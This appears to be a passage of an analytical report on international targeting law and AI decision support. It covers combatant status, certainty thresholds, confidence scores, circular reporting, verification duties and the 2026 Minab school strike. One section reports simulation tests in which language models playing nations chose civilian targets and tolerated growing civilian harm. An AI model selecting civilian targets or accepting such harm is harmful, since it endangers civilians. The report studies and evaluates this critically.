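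Governments also disagree about objects that help pay for a war. The United States interprets the definition to include "war-sustaining" objects, which could cover an oil field whose exports fund the enemy. The study group says this has no basis in current law, since almost any civilian activity indirectly sustains a war effort, but it accepts attacks on an oil facility that fuels the enemy's forces. An analyst who sees tanker trucks leaving a refinery would therefore have to find out who is buying the fuel. If it is all for export, the legal advice a commander gets would depend on which interpretation the force follows.

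### The test for people

A person's status depends on membership, conduct and physical condition, as the table sets out.

| Person | Lawful to attack? | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant in a state's armed forces | Yes, even when not fighting | Return to civilian life, surrender, capture or a disabling wound |
| Member of an organized armed group | Yes, but who counts as a member is in dispute | Leaving the group or the relevant role, surrender, capture or a disabling wound |
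| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Only during each specific act | The end of the act, including the return from it |
| Any other civilian | No | Taking a direct part in hostilities |
| Person *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") through surrender, capture or wounds | No | A hostile act or an attempt to escape |
| Military medical or religious personnel | No | Harmful acts outside their protected role |

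For regular soldiers, a uniform is usually good evidence of membership in the armed forces, and a camera may be able to detect it. But a medic may wear the same uniform as a rifleman, and a soldier who is lying still may be asleep, taking cover or too badly wounded to fight. An attacker may lawfully shoot a sleeping soldier but not one who is too badly wounded to fight.

Civilians who join in the fighting are harder to recognize. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) gives the ICRC's position that an act must meet three criteria to count as direct participation. It must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. There must be a direct causal link between the act and that harm. The act must also be designed to support one side at the expense of the other.

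A civilian who drives ammunition to a gun crew in action meets all three criteria. One who drives the same crates from a factory to a distant port probably fails the second, because too many steps separate the trip from any harm. Video of the truck might look the same in both cases. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a mine or clearing a ditch. Under Melzer's guidance, a person whose status remains in doubt must be protected as a civilian.

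A civilian who takes part in fighting loses protection from attack only while preparing for a specific act, travelling to it, carrying it out and returning. A farmer who fights on some nights without joining an armed group is a lawful target on those nights but is protected again in his field the next day. A database that permanently lists him as a "fighter" may be accurate about his past but wrong about whether he is a lawful target now.

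*Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) explains that a person's legal status depends on their function and conduct at the time of the attack, so an official calling someone a "terrorist" does not change it. At Barisha, General McKenzie's description of the men in the van as militants could support the strike only if facts about their role or behavior backed it up.

The second burst of fire there also raised the question of whether the men were fleeing or too badly wounded to fight. An attacker may generally keep shooting at a fleeing combatant, because running away is not surrender, but may not shoot at one too badly wounded to fight. A helicopter crew watching men scramble out of a burning van at night may find it very hard to tell the difference.

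### Who belongs to an armed group?

Soldiers in wars between states have a formal combatant status that does not exist in wars between a state and an armed group. Many armed groups also have no uniforms, payroll or enlistment papers, and ties of family or tribe can look like membership. Lawyers have proposed two main ways to decide who belongs to such a group.

Melzer limits the armed group to people with a "continuous combat function," meaning that their continuing role is to take a direct part in hostilities. Its cooks and bookkeepers remain civilians, even if they work only for the group. According to the guidance, as quoted in Every Casualty's *Organised Armed Groups*, people may openly show a combat function through "uniforms, distinctive signs or certain weapons," which a sensor can sometimes detect. When fighters hide them, staff have to infer the function from other evidence.

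The US approach is broader. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) treats people as liable to attack if they are sufficiently associated with an armed group. According to Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group*, signs of membership can be formal, such as holding a rank or carrying the group's documents, or behavioral, such as following its directions or traveling along particular clandestine routes. Another sign is performing tasks like those of a state army's combat support or service support troops, such as supply and maintenance.

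Supporters of the US approach argue that both sides should be treated equally. Krebsbach (2017) compares the two positions in *Totality of the Circumstances* and explains that people in support roles can be targeted if they serve in a state's armed forces but, on the ICRC's view, not if they do the same work for an armed group. An army cook can therefore be lawfully attacked while an armed group's cook cannot, which seems to reward the side that does not wear uniforms.

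The main objection is that an attacker has to guess who cooks for an armed group, whereas armies can usually prove who their cooks are. Just Security warns that the manual's signs may expose people to attack who have only weak links to a group's military operations. Smugglers and displaced families, for example, may travel the same secret routes as fighters. Melzer's guidance is, by its own terms, not binding on states, so a government can reject it without breaking any treaty. But the concern about mistaken identity remains whichever reading of the law is better.

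The choice also affects what counts as a machine error. Suppose an armed group has 700 fighters and 300 people who cook, keep accounts or repair vehicles. A system that flagged all 1,000 and nobody else could be error-free by the US standard. By the ICRC's standard, 300 of those flags, or 30%, would be false positives. Somebody has to choose a definition before engineers can label the training data or measure accuracy, so they cannot settle this by improving the model.

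### How an early error passes through a perfect system

Legal classification can cover a whole group of people at once. The United States does this when it declares an armed group hostile, which authorizes its forces to attack the group's members. The Department of Defense lets only certain officials make that declaration.

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) separates this legal classification, which he calls legal qualification, from four later stages: choosing a classification method, choosing the features it will use, classifying each person or object, and identifying and locating the target. He argues that the duty to verify targets applies at every stage because an error at any one can kill civilians.

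Suppose a force is fighting an armed group that also runs a town. The force's lawyers wrongly decide that everyone on the group's payroll is a lawful target, although the payroll includes teachers and street cleaners. Software then matches every name correctly, and drones find the right people. The force kills teachers, yet the software would score 100% on an accuracy test because it did what its users told it to do.

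Even if the lawyers correctly limit the class to fighters, the staff must choose how to recognize them, perhaps by having soldiers question people at checkpoints or by having a program analyze phone records. Phone records may not distinguish a fighter from a man who has a fighter's old phone. If they don't, the program will produce false positives even when it runs as designed. Wolf notes that an AI-supported method is not necessarily worse than a human one, so a force has to compare their actual error rates.

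The choice of features can introduce another error. Wolf distinguishes legally determinative features, the facts that make someone a lawful target, from proxy features, which only tend to occur alongside them. Carrying munitions for an armed group could be a legally determinative feature. An enemy uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are targetable for belonging to the armed forces. It is a very reliable proxy in many wars between states. According to press reports, Israel used much weaker proxies, such as frequent changes of phone or address, to look for members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

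Several weak proxies may be informative together. In Wolf's invented example, someone with all ten of a system's chosen features has a 90% chance of belonging to the target class. With nine, the chance may fall to 80% or 75%, depending on which is missing. Even if the software measures all ten features perfectly, one in ten of the people who have them does not belong to the target class. Those people do change phones and move house often, so rechecking the records would not reveal the mistake.

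A classification error in Wolf's sense occurs when the software or its operator gets the features themselves wrong. For example, a program might merge the records of two men with the same name and attribute one man's contacts to the other. Even a perfect tracking system would then lead the force to the wrongly listed man.

A human check can catch some of these errors if it uses information that the software did not. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that operators of Lavender, the Israeli system that rates people, checked only that a proposed target was male. The report's accuracy is in dispute, and Wolf uses it as an illustration without endorsing it. If operators did work that way, the check could have removed women whom the system had flagged by mistake, but it would have passed every man, including civilians.

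Finally, the force has to find the right person or building. A fighter on the list may have lent his phone to his brother, and an attack on the phone's location would then kill the brother. In a similar example from Wolf, staff carefully collect evidence that a factory is a military objective, but the pilots fly so high for their own safety that they cannot tell it from similar-looking civilian factories. NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because the attackers mistook it for another building, not because anyone had decided that the embassy was a lawful target.

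Conventional targeting often needs only one of these last two steps. Soldiers who meet an armed man classify him as an enemy fighter without learning his name, while a team hunting a known commander has to identify him but not classify him again. A system that selects people from records and finds them later has to do both. If 90% of the people on its list are fighters and it locates the right person 90% of the time, only 81% of attacks will reach a fighter who was on the list, assuming that the errors are independent and that the lawyers defined the class correctly.

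### Tests of language models

Wolf found few concrete signs that states intended to use AI for legal classification in the way they use it to classify and identify targets. Nothing in the reporting on Lavender suggests that software decided whether Hamas members were lawful targets. Military Times later reported that Claude drafts legal justifications for strikes, which suggests that language models have moved closer to that decision, although drafting a justification is different from deciding a target's status.

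Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how three off-the-shelf language models choose military targets. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 acted as nations in 90 simulated crises across three regions, making decisions over several turns as each crisis developed. Drinkall measured how often the models selected civilian and dual-use targets, and used a simulated casualty value to measure how much civilian harm they would tolerate.

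All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini's 0.90. Llama's mean casualty value was 28.4, compared with 17.6 for Gemini. Tolerance for harm also grew during the crises, from a mean of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A single-question test might have missed that change.

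These results are a reason not to let an untested model propose targets, but they do not predict how military systems would behave. Drinkall acknowledges this limit for proprietary systems adapted for military use. Developers have since released newer models, and a version tuned for the armed forces, such as Scale AI's Defense Llama, might do better or worse. If Drinkall divided the simulations evenly, each model had only 30, enough to notice a fourfold difference but too few to measure small ones.

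The tests are even weaker evidence of how good a model's legal advice is. Researchers have to classify targets as civilian or dual-use before they can count the strikes on them. In a real operation, that classification is much of the legal adviser's work, and the evidence is often incomplete or out of date. An attack on a power station can also be lawful, so the dual-use rate doesn't measure violations. And a model might explain Article 52(2) correctly when asked but still choose a civilian target while playing a nation under pressure, or avoid every civilian target in the game but give bad advice about a real bridge.

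A better test would give models and experienced military lawyers the same case files, with some facts missing, and compare their answers and requests for further information. Its designers would still have to decide how to grade answers about whether an armed group's cook is a lawful target, since the ICRC and the Pentagon disagree on this.

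## How certain must the decision-maker be?

Even when lawyers agree on whom an army may attack, a commander may not know whether the man on the screen is one of those people. Additional Protocol I has two rules for this kind of doubt. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, that person "shall be considered to be a civilian." Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is in doubt must presume that the enemy is not using a house, a school, a place of worship or any other object normally dedicated to civilian purposes for military action.

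The rule for objects is narrow. Law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts explain in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts from West Point's Lieber Institute, that it leaves out vehicles and communication facilities and applies only to doubt about an object's use, not its location or purpose. On their reading, the van at Barisha would fall outside Article 52(3), although Article 50(1) would cover the men inside it. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on objects the rule doesn't cover.

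Neither article bound US forces at Barisha as treaty law, because the United States has not joined the protocol, which governs wars between states. The rules could apply there only as customary law, and lawyers also disagree about whether they do. The legal scholar Adil Haque, quoted in Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, says that the rule of doubt is now widely accepted as customary law, while Nasu and Watts call the question unsettled.

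The articles also don't specify how much doubt requires a commander to treat someone as a civilian. When states negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, Belgium and Britain proposed treating a person as a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. The other delegates rejected this and adopted nothing more precise. Taken literally, the final text would bar an attack whenever a commander had any doubt, but according to Lawfare, a website on national security law, no authority or scholar currently defends that reading. Nobody seems to defend attacks on mere speculation either, which leaves a wide range of possible thresholds. Britain's military manual requires troops to treat someone as a civilian only in cases of "substantial doubt," and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops.

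### What the Pentagon changed in 2023

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as first issued in 2015, stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. It argued that adopting one would demand more certainty than war allows and encourage enemies to hide among civilians. *Misdirected* (Haque, 2017), a critique of the manual's targeting rules, accused it of misinforming US forces about the law.

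The Pentagon reversed its position in an update to its Law of War Manual on July 31, 2023. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. If nothing indicates whether someone is a fighter, that person counts as a civilian. Commanders who "have some doubt" may still attack if they decide in good faith on the available information, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce civilian harm. According to a footnote, the presumption should not be read as a set of courtroom rules of evidence. Krass, who announced the change as the department's general counsel, notes in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the manual gives the department's views and not necessarily those of the whole US government.

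Commanders therefore start from a presumption, but the manual does not state how much evidence is enough to overcome it. Arthur van Coller, who surveys the debate in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, reports that this omission troubled several military lawyers. Geoffrey Corn thinks it undermines the presumption's value. Brian Cox asks how a legal adviser can tell a commander to presume that a target is a civilian without being able to say what would overcome the presumption. Nasu and Watts object instead that the manual's presumption applies to everyone from the outset, whereas the protocol's rules apply only in cases of doubt. They fear this could make soldiers hesitate.

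Suppose a program gives a man a rating of 0.57 as a likely member of an armed group, and staff know nothing else about him. The rating is information that points toward membership, but it overcomes the presumption that he is a civilian only if relying on it would be reasonable. Under the manual, that may depend on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage expected. If there were hours to spare and no troops in danger, an officer would struggle to defend an attack based on the rating alone.

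### Six answers to the question

Governments and scholars have proposed several standards, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Standard | Origin | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial doubt | British military manual | Treat a person as a civilian if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of all available information |
| Reasonable certainty | US definition of "positive identification"; Israel's stated standard in Gaza in 2014 | Reasonable certainty that the target is a lawful one |
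| Near certainty | 2013 US policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields | Near certainty that the target is present and that no non-combatants will be hurt |
| Reasonable belief | Haque | Evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence to the contrary and is substantial enough to justify any belief |
| Tiers | Corn | Reasonable suspicion for regular troops and equipment, rising to clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets away from active hostilities |
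| No single threshold | Schmitt and Schauss | Certainty that varies with the value of the attack and the harm from a mistake |

The "near certainty" standard, which sounds like the strictest of these, partly concerned whether the approved target was present. The first Trump administration reportedly lowered that requirement to reasonable certainty, while keeping near certainty that civilians would not be hurt. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* points out that presence is separate from lawfulness. If everyone in a house is an enemy fighter, the law of distinction does not require an attacker to know whether a particular commander is among them. Conversely, staff can be nearly certain that they have found the man on their list without having good evidence that he belongs on it.

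"Reasonable certainty" is vague enough to cover most of the other standards. Lt. Col. John Merriam, quoted in Just Security, explains that reasonableness may approach certainty at a high headquarters with ample intelligence and time, while a soldier on the ground needs much less. The ICRC, in its guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, similarly calls for the certainty "that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances," which depends on the intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake might do.

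### Should a valuable target need less proof?

Schmitt and Schauss go further than Merriam. They argue that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept, and they express this as a formula:

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

The probability of achieving the effect is the product of the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the weapon kills or destroys it, and the chance that this loss produces the effect the attacker wants. For example, killing an insurgent commander may disrupt his group for months, or a deputy may replace him the same day.

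For an attack on one person, the weapon is equally likely to kill a fighter or a civilian, so that term cancels out. Let p be the chance that the identification is correct, n the link between the death and the desired effect, V the value of that effect and H the value placed on the harm to a wrongly targeted civilian. The formula then becomes

p × n × V > (1 − p) × H, or p > H ÷ (H + n × V)

If H and n are both 1 and an ordinary fighter's death is worth 0.25 on the same scale, the attacker must be more than 80% sure of the identification. If a senior commander's death is worth 4, the attacker need only be more than 20% sure, so the attack could go ahead even if the person was probably a civilian. These numbers are invented, and Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically. But they also say that disrupting enemy command during a battle may justify an attack despite "a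 significant likelihood of misidentification."

Haque would not allow the 20% attack. In his view, an attacker must always reasonably believe that a target is lawful, however valuable it is. Above that minimum, he too lets the required certainty depend on the stakes. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they currently threaten nobody, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents before he attacks. If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, he need only be reasonably confident that they are insurgents, and if they seem about to attack many more, a reasonable belief is enough. The required certainty rises steeply as the danger falls, because Haque holds that mistakenly killing an innocent person is morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill.

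One can extend this reasoning to argue for a single high threshold. An attacker may never target a known civilian, however great the advantage, so it seems odd that a large enough advantage should excuse attacking a probable one. The person who estimates the advantage is usually also the person who wants to strike, so a standard that loosens as that estimate rises will be loosest when the temptation to strike is greatest. If a force carries out 1,000 attacks, each with exactly an 80% chance that the target is lawful, about 200 will hit people or objects it had no right to attack. Staff could also train to a fixed threshold and reviewers could check decisions against it, which would answer Cox's complaint.

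The reply is that one threshold cannot suit both a firefight and a planned raid. If it is high, soldiers under fire can't meet it. A rapporteur at the treaty negotiations warned against drafting a rule that "we know in advance is unlikely to be lived up to." If the threshold is low enough for the firefight, it gives too much latitude to a headquarters that has watched a house for three weeks. Michael Schmitt, writing on his own in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), adds that the law already compares military advantage with civilian harm under the proportionality rule, so a similar comparison is appropriate here. (Whether doubt about a target's status should also count in that later balancing is a separate dispute.)

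The argument from time and danger is the more persuasive part of this reply, because urgency can prevent a commander from learning more, while a target's value is mainly a reason for wanting to strike anyway. Value can legitimately matter when sparing the target would probably lead to deaths, but Haque's approach already allows for that without permitting attacks on people who are probably civilians. The rival approaches may not differ much in practice for planned strikes, since each requires a lot from a staff with time and good intelligence.

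Under a contextual standard, the troops at Barisha would have needed relatively little certainty before firing the first burst, when they had seconds to react, and more before the second, when the van no longer threatened them.

### From 0.95 to 0.68

None of these standards comes with a percentage, so a confidence score cannot meet one simply by being high. The score may also answer only part of the question. Suppose the enemy is moving rockets on ordinary flatbed trucks, and software labels a vehicle outside a warehouse "flatbed truck" with a score of 0.95. Assume that the score is calibrated for this area, so that it is a true probability. An attack on the vehicle as a rocket carrier depends on three facts:

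- The object is a flatbed truck: 0.95.
- If it is a flatbed truck, the enemy is using it to move rockets: 0.8.
- If both are true, the record is current, so nobody has unloaded the truck since: 0.9.

The probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.68. In 1,000 such cases, 950 of the objects would be flatbed trucks, 760 of those would have been carrying rockets, and 684 would still be carrying them. The commander would be wrong in the other 316. The screen would show 0.95 every time, because the classifier assessed only the type of vehicle.

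The "if" in the second and third lines matters because each figure has to be a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that the earlier ones are true. If staff instead took three separate averages of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9 from the same set of cases, multiplying them would be correct only if the three facts were independent. Otherwise the answer could lie anywhere between 0.65, if the failures never coincided, and 0.80, if they overlapped as much as possible. Averages from a wider set of cases can mislead staff further. For example, loaded rocket trucks probably leave sooner than most vehicles. If 90% of all vehicle records in the province are current but only 60% of those for loaded rocket trucks are, the right calculation is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.46, and the object is more likely than not to be something else.

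A probability of 0.68 would satisfy a "more likely than not" test but fall short of near certainty in any ordinary sense. Reasonable belief is harder to judge, because lawyers could argue over whether odds of about two to one mean the evidence "clearly outweighs" the alternative. If the Schmitt and Schauss formula set the threshold for attacking this truck at 80%, the attack would appear to qualify on the screen's figure but would fail on the correct one.

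Haque's standard also requires evidence with enough weight or reliability to justify forming a belief at all, which no single probability can express. An analyst might arrive at 0.68 after watching the warehouse for a week, or after seeing one blurred frame and making two guesses. If the guesses are so rough that the 0.8 could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9, and the 0.9 anything from 0.8 to 0.95, the combined figure ranges from 0.53 to 0.81. A commander who hears only "68%" doesn't know which kind of evidence he has. He also has to consider what else his staff could find out. If a drone could show within ten minutes whether the rockets are still there, and the truck is not about to leave, he still has a feasible precaution to take.

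Sometimes a commander can reduce uncertainty without improving the software. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, describes a hypothetical autonomous drone that recognizes enemy armored vehicles 99% of the time but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armored vehicle. Trumbull suggests flying it at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses usually park.

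Suppose the drone searches an area with 20 armored vehicles and 100 school buses. It would pick out about 20 armored vehicles and 10 buses, so a third of its targets would be buses. If the exclusion zones removed 90 of the buses from its search, it would pick out about one bus, and 95% of its targets would be armored vehicles. Nearly all of this improvement comes from restricting where the drone flies. Flying at night protects the children, but a parked bus is still a civilian object, and the drone is no better at recognizing it.

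### When two reports are really one

A decision-maker can become more certain by finding a second source. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of an insurgent commander who may be in a building. Several sources of intelligence that place him there give an attacker more certainty than one, but only if the sources are independent of one another.

Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance that the person being targeted is in the building, or odds of one to four. An informant then says that he is there. If such a report is six times as likely when he is there as when he isn't, the odds become six to four, or 60%. A second report of the same quality, from someone who saw him independently, multiplies the odds by six again, to 36 to 4, or 90%.

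Now suppose that the second report came from an allied intelligence service that had heard the claim from the same informant. The ally would have sent the same report whether the informant was right or wrong, so the odds should stay at six to four. Intelligence staff call it circular reporting when one claim arrives through several channels and looks like confirmation. An officer who treats the reports as independent will be 90% sure when he should be 60% sure.

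Software adds ways for one claim to be counted more than once. The ally may enter the informant's claim in a database, and a program may use that database to raise the rating of the house. A language model may then summarize the informant's report, the ally's report and the rating as "multiple sources." A program can also count its own output as evidence. An analyst may add a man to a list of suspects because the program flagged him. If the program later counts his place on the list as evidence, his rating rises although nobody has learned anything new about him. To catch this, staff need to trace each item to the person or sensor that first produced it and count those origins, not the documents. Separate origins can also share a weakness. Two informants may repeat the same village rumor, or the same fog may obscure the images from two cameras.

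### Doubt about facts, the model and the law

"How sure are you?" can refer to several kinds of uncertainty, each with a different remedy. If a program flags a man as a fuel driver for an armed group, staff may be unsure whether he drives the truck, or whether he still works for the group. This is uncertainty about facts, and watching him for longer may reduce it.

Staff may also be unsure how far to trust the program's rating of the man if engineers tested it outside his province. Watching him won't reveal the program's error rate, although it may tell staff enough about him that they no longer need the rating. To learn how reliable the program is in his province, they have to check a sample of its ratings against cases there for which they know the truth.

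Even if the staff know exactly what a driver for an armed group does, the law may be uncertain. He may be a targetable member of the group under the US standard and a civilian under the ICRC's. Neither surveillance nor testing can settle that, so the commander needs a legal adviser and a government position on the law. Combining all of these uncertainties into one number would hide which one the staff face. A commander who hears "70%" might send another drone to watch the driver when his job is already known and only his legal status is in doubt.

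Researchers disagree about whether AI will reduce uncertainty overall. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025), a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that AI will make targeting law more mechanical and objective, including parts that are now relatively indeterminate. This is most plausible for questions of fact. Software that searches a month of video can find when a truck arrived or detect that it left an hour ago, which would remove much of the doubt about whether a record is current. It would help less in deciding whether a fuel driver is a member of an armed group, because a program can apply one answer consistently even if that answer is wrong.

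Trumbull focuses on the uncertainties that autonomous weapons add. Their users may not know whether the weapon will identify objects correctly in a new environment, or when and where it will strike. If it keeps learning after launch, its behavior may also change without anyone's input. Users of decision support systems face the same doubt about identification, but a person who approves each attack can at least see when and where it will happen. In the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, Kobi Leins and Helen Durham raise a problem that affects both kinds of system. The "available information" on which the US presumption depends increasingly comes from commercial satellites and software companies. They ask whether commanders can be expected to know how to question such data, and who is responsible if somebody has tampered with it.

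If the law requires as much certainty as an attacker can reasonably achieve, software that does a night's searching in a minute should raise the standard, because it makes more checks feasible. But a force may instead use the time saved to attack more targets. A commander who attacks despite doubts has a weaker excuse if he had only two minutes to decide because his staff had scheduled forty strikes that night than if a launcher was about to fire.

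## How is a target verified, and how does verification fail?

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection, such as a hospital. The United States has the same duty under customary law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement on the US strike that destroyed a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

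### What "feasible" lets a commander weigh

A 1980 treaty protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain and several other states adopted the same wording for Additional Protocol I. A commander may therefore consider how long the target will stay in place, whether a drone is available, how dangerous a reconnaissance flight would be and whether a closer look would reveal the attack. The commander must also consider how many civilians a mistake could kill.

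According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Voss (2025) quotes in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, commanders need not know every target personally, but "even if there is only slight doubt," they must call for more information and, if necessary, more reconnaissance. They must also make "a serious check" of the information's accuracy. Voss, a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, adds that collecting more intelligence is sometimes not feasible, and the commander then has to decide what is reasonable on the intelligence available.

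Part of the duty to verify targets arises long before any attack. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on potential targets. It also called the duty high but not absolute. It reasoned that one failure does not prove that precautions were generally inadequate if they have worked in a very high percentage of cases.

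Verification is a separate requirement from certainty. A commander who is 95% sure of a target may still break the rule if he doesn't use a drone already overhead that could resolve the remaining doubt. Another may carry out every feasible check, which is all the verification the law requires, and still have to call off the attack because he is only 50% sure.

### The ordinary checks

Verification of a fixed site usually starts with a database. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets, each with a "basic encyclopedia" entry, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* explains. Staff build a target folder around the entry, with images, coordinates, a description of what the site does and the reasons for considering it a military objective.

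The folder should show when somebody last reviewed the target, but that date can mislead. If an analyst corrected the coordinates last week, the record may look current even though nobody has examined the site's function for ten years. A reader needs to know the date of the evidence as well as the date of the last edit.

Staff then compare the target with a no-strike list, which records places that the force must not attack. In the US military, civilian harm teams help compile these lists, which include schools and religious and cultural sites, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). If analysts have recorded a school as a naval building and nobody has added it to the list, a search of the list will find no conflict. Staff can reduce this risk by also looking for signs of civilian life around the coordinates.

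Analysts also check targets against independent sources. In one of Voss's examples, analysts with a blurry image ask for electronic intelligence from the same coordinates to see whether anything there emits signals like those of a military radar. In another, they start with a radar signal and request an image to confirm it, and the image shows a large apartment complex nearby.

Finally, somebody should look at the target again shortly before the attack. Wes Bryant, a former targeting adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that targeteers commonly start with outdated imagery. He said they must then corroborate it and examine the target and nearby civilians as close to real time as possible. A cruise missile may fly for an hour or more, so even a look just before launch can be out of date by impact.

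### The school at Minab

On Saturday, February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Saturday is a school day there. The school was beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful part of Iran's armed forces, and other missiles hit the base the same morning. Two missiles struck the school building and its grounds, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

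Counts of the dead differ. CNN relayed Iranian state media's figures in a March report, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (KSL). *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) gives Amnesty International's count. Airwars spent months identifying victims from open sources, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike that killed* (2026).

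| Who counted | Children | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in KSL | At least 168 | 14 | At least 182 |
| Iranian authorities, in Human Rights Watch | Not given | Not given | At least 175 |
| Amnesty International, in Straight Arrow News | 120 | 36 | 156 |
| Airwars, victims identified by name | 123 | 34 | 157 (estimated range 157 to 168) |

The Airwars figure is the firmest minimum because each death is matched to a name. Its 34 adults include 26 school staff and five parents, each of whom lost at least one child. Some of the disagreement may come from a mix-up over the number 168. State media gave it as the number of children, while Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gave it as the minimum number of people killed.

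The building had once been part of the base, and satellite images from 2013 show both inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, KSL reports. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground, and one from December 2025 shows dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard. A Reuters investigation found that the school also had a website and active social media accounts. A web search and commercial satellite images could have shown that the building was a school.

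In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA information. The missiles seem to have hit where they were aimed, but one official told The Intercept that the military had mistaken the school for part of the base.

It is unclear how old the information was. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* describes a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. But imagery that old would date from about 2019, after the fence, the painted walls and the soccer pitch appeared. If the reported age is right, the officials either had a poor image or did not recognize what was in it. According to Newser, former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that analysts had missed subtle but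 important changes in the images, which is closer to the second explanation.

At least one analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to the Los Angeles Times. People who later built target lists from the main database had no reason to know that the analyst's note existed.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

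CNN reported on July 7 that the Pentagon's target databases had also contained warnings about old records. Three sources said senior commanders knew from these warnings that intelligence on some Iranian targets was years out of date and needed re-vetting, but approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Straight Arrow News.

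Analysts had not finished updating the records before the war. They started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones until later, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. This order makes sense if the main worry is location, since a missile launcher can move overnight. But a building's use, and with it its legal status, can change while its coordinates stay correct.

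It is also unclear whether anyone had recently reviewed this record. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July that the military had continued to revalidate the school as a target after the analyst's warning. If so, the record may have had a fairly recent review date, and the reviews were too shallow to catch the mistake. Kaine asked what procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for staff to review it afterward.

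Civilian harm specialists might have provided another check. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that no one from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. A review might still have missed the error, since the specialists might have worked from the same database.

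A better check may have been feasible. The planners were preparing more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours and had a legitimate military interest in paralyzing Iran's forces before they could respond. But the United States chose both the date and the length of the list. Looking at a recent image of each of 1,000 sites for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. A full review takes much longer, but ten minutes might be enough to notice a soccer pitch. Planners could also have left sites with outdated records for a later day, unless they had a strong reason to hit one immediately.

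The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence." It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding. According to Human Rights Watch, a serious violation is a war crime only if individuals acted with criminal intent, meaning deliberately or recklessly. CNN's account matters here because a commander who knew that a record was out of date and used it anyway is more open to a charge of recklessness than one who never saw the warning.

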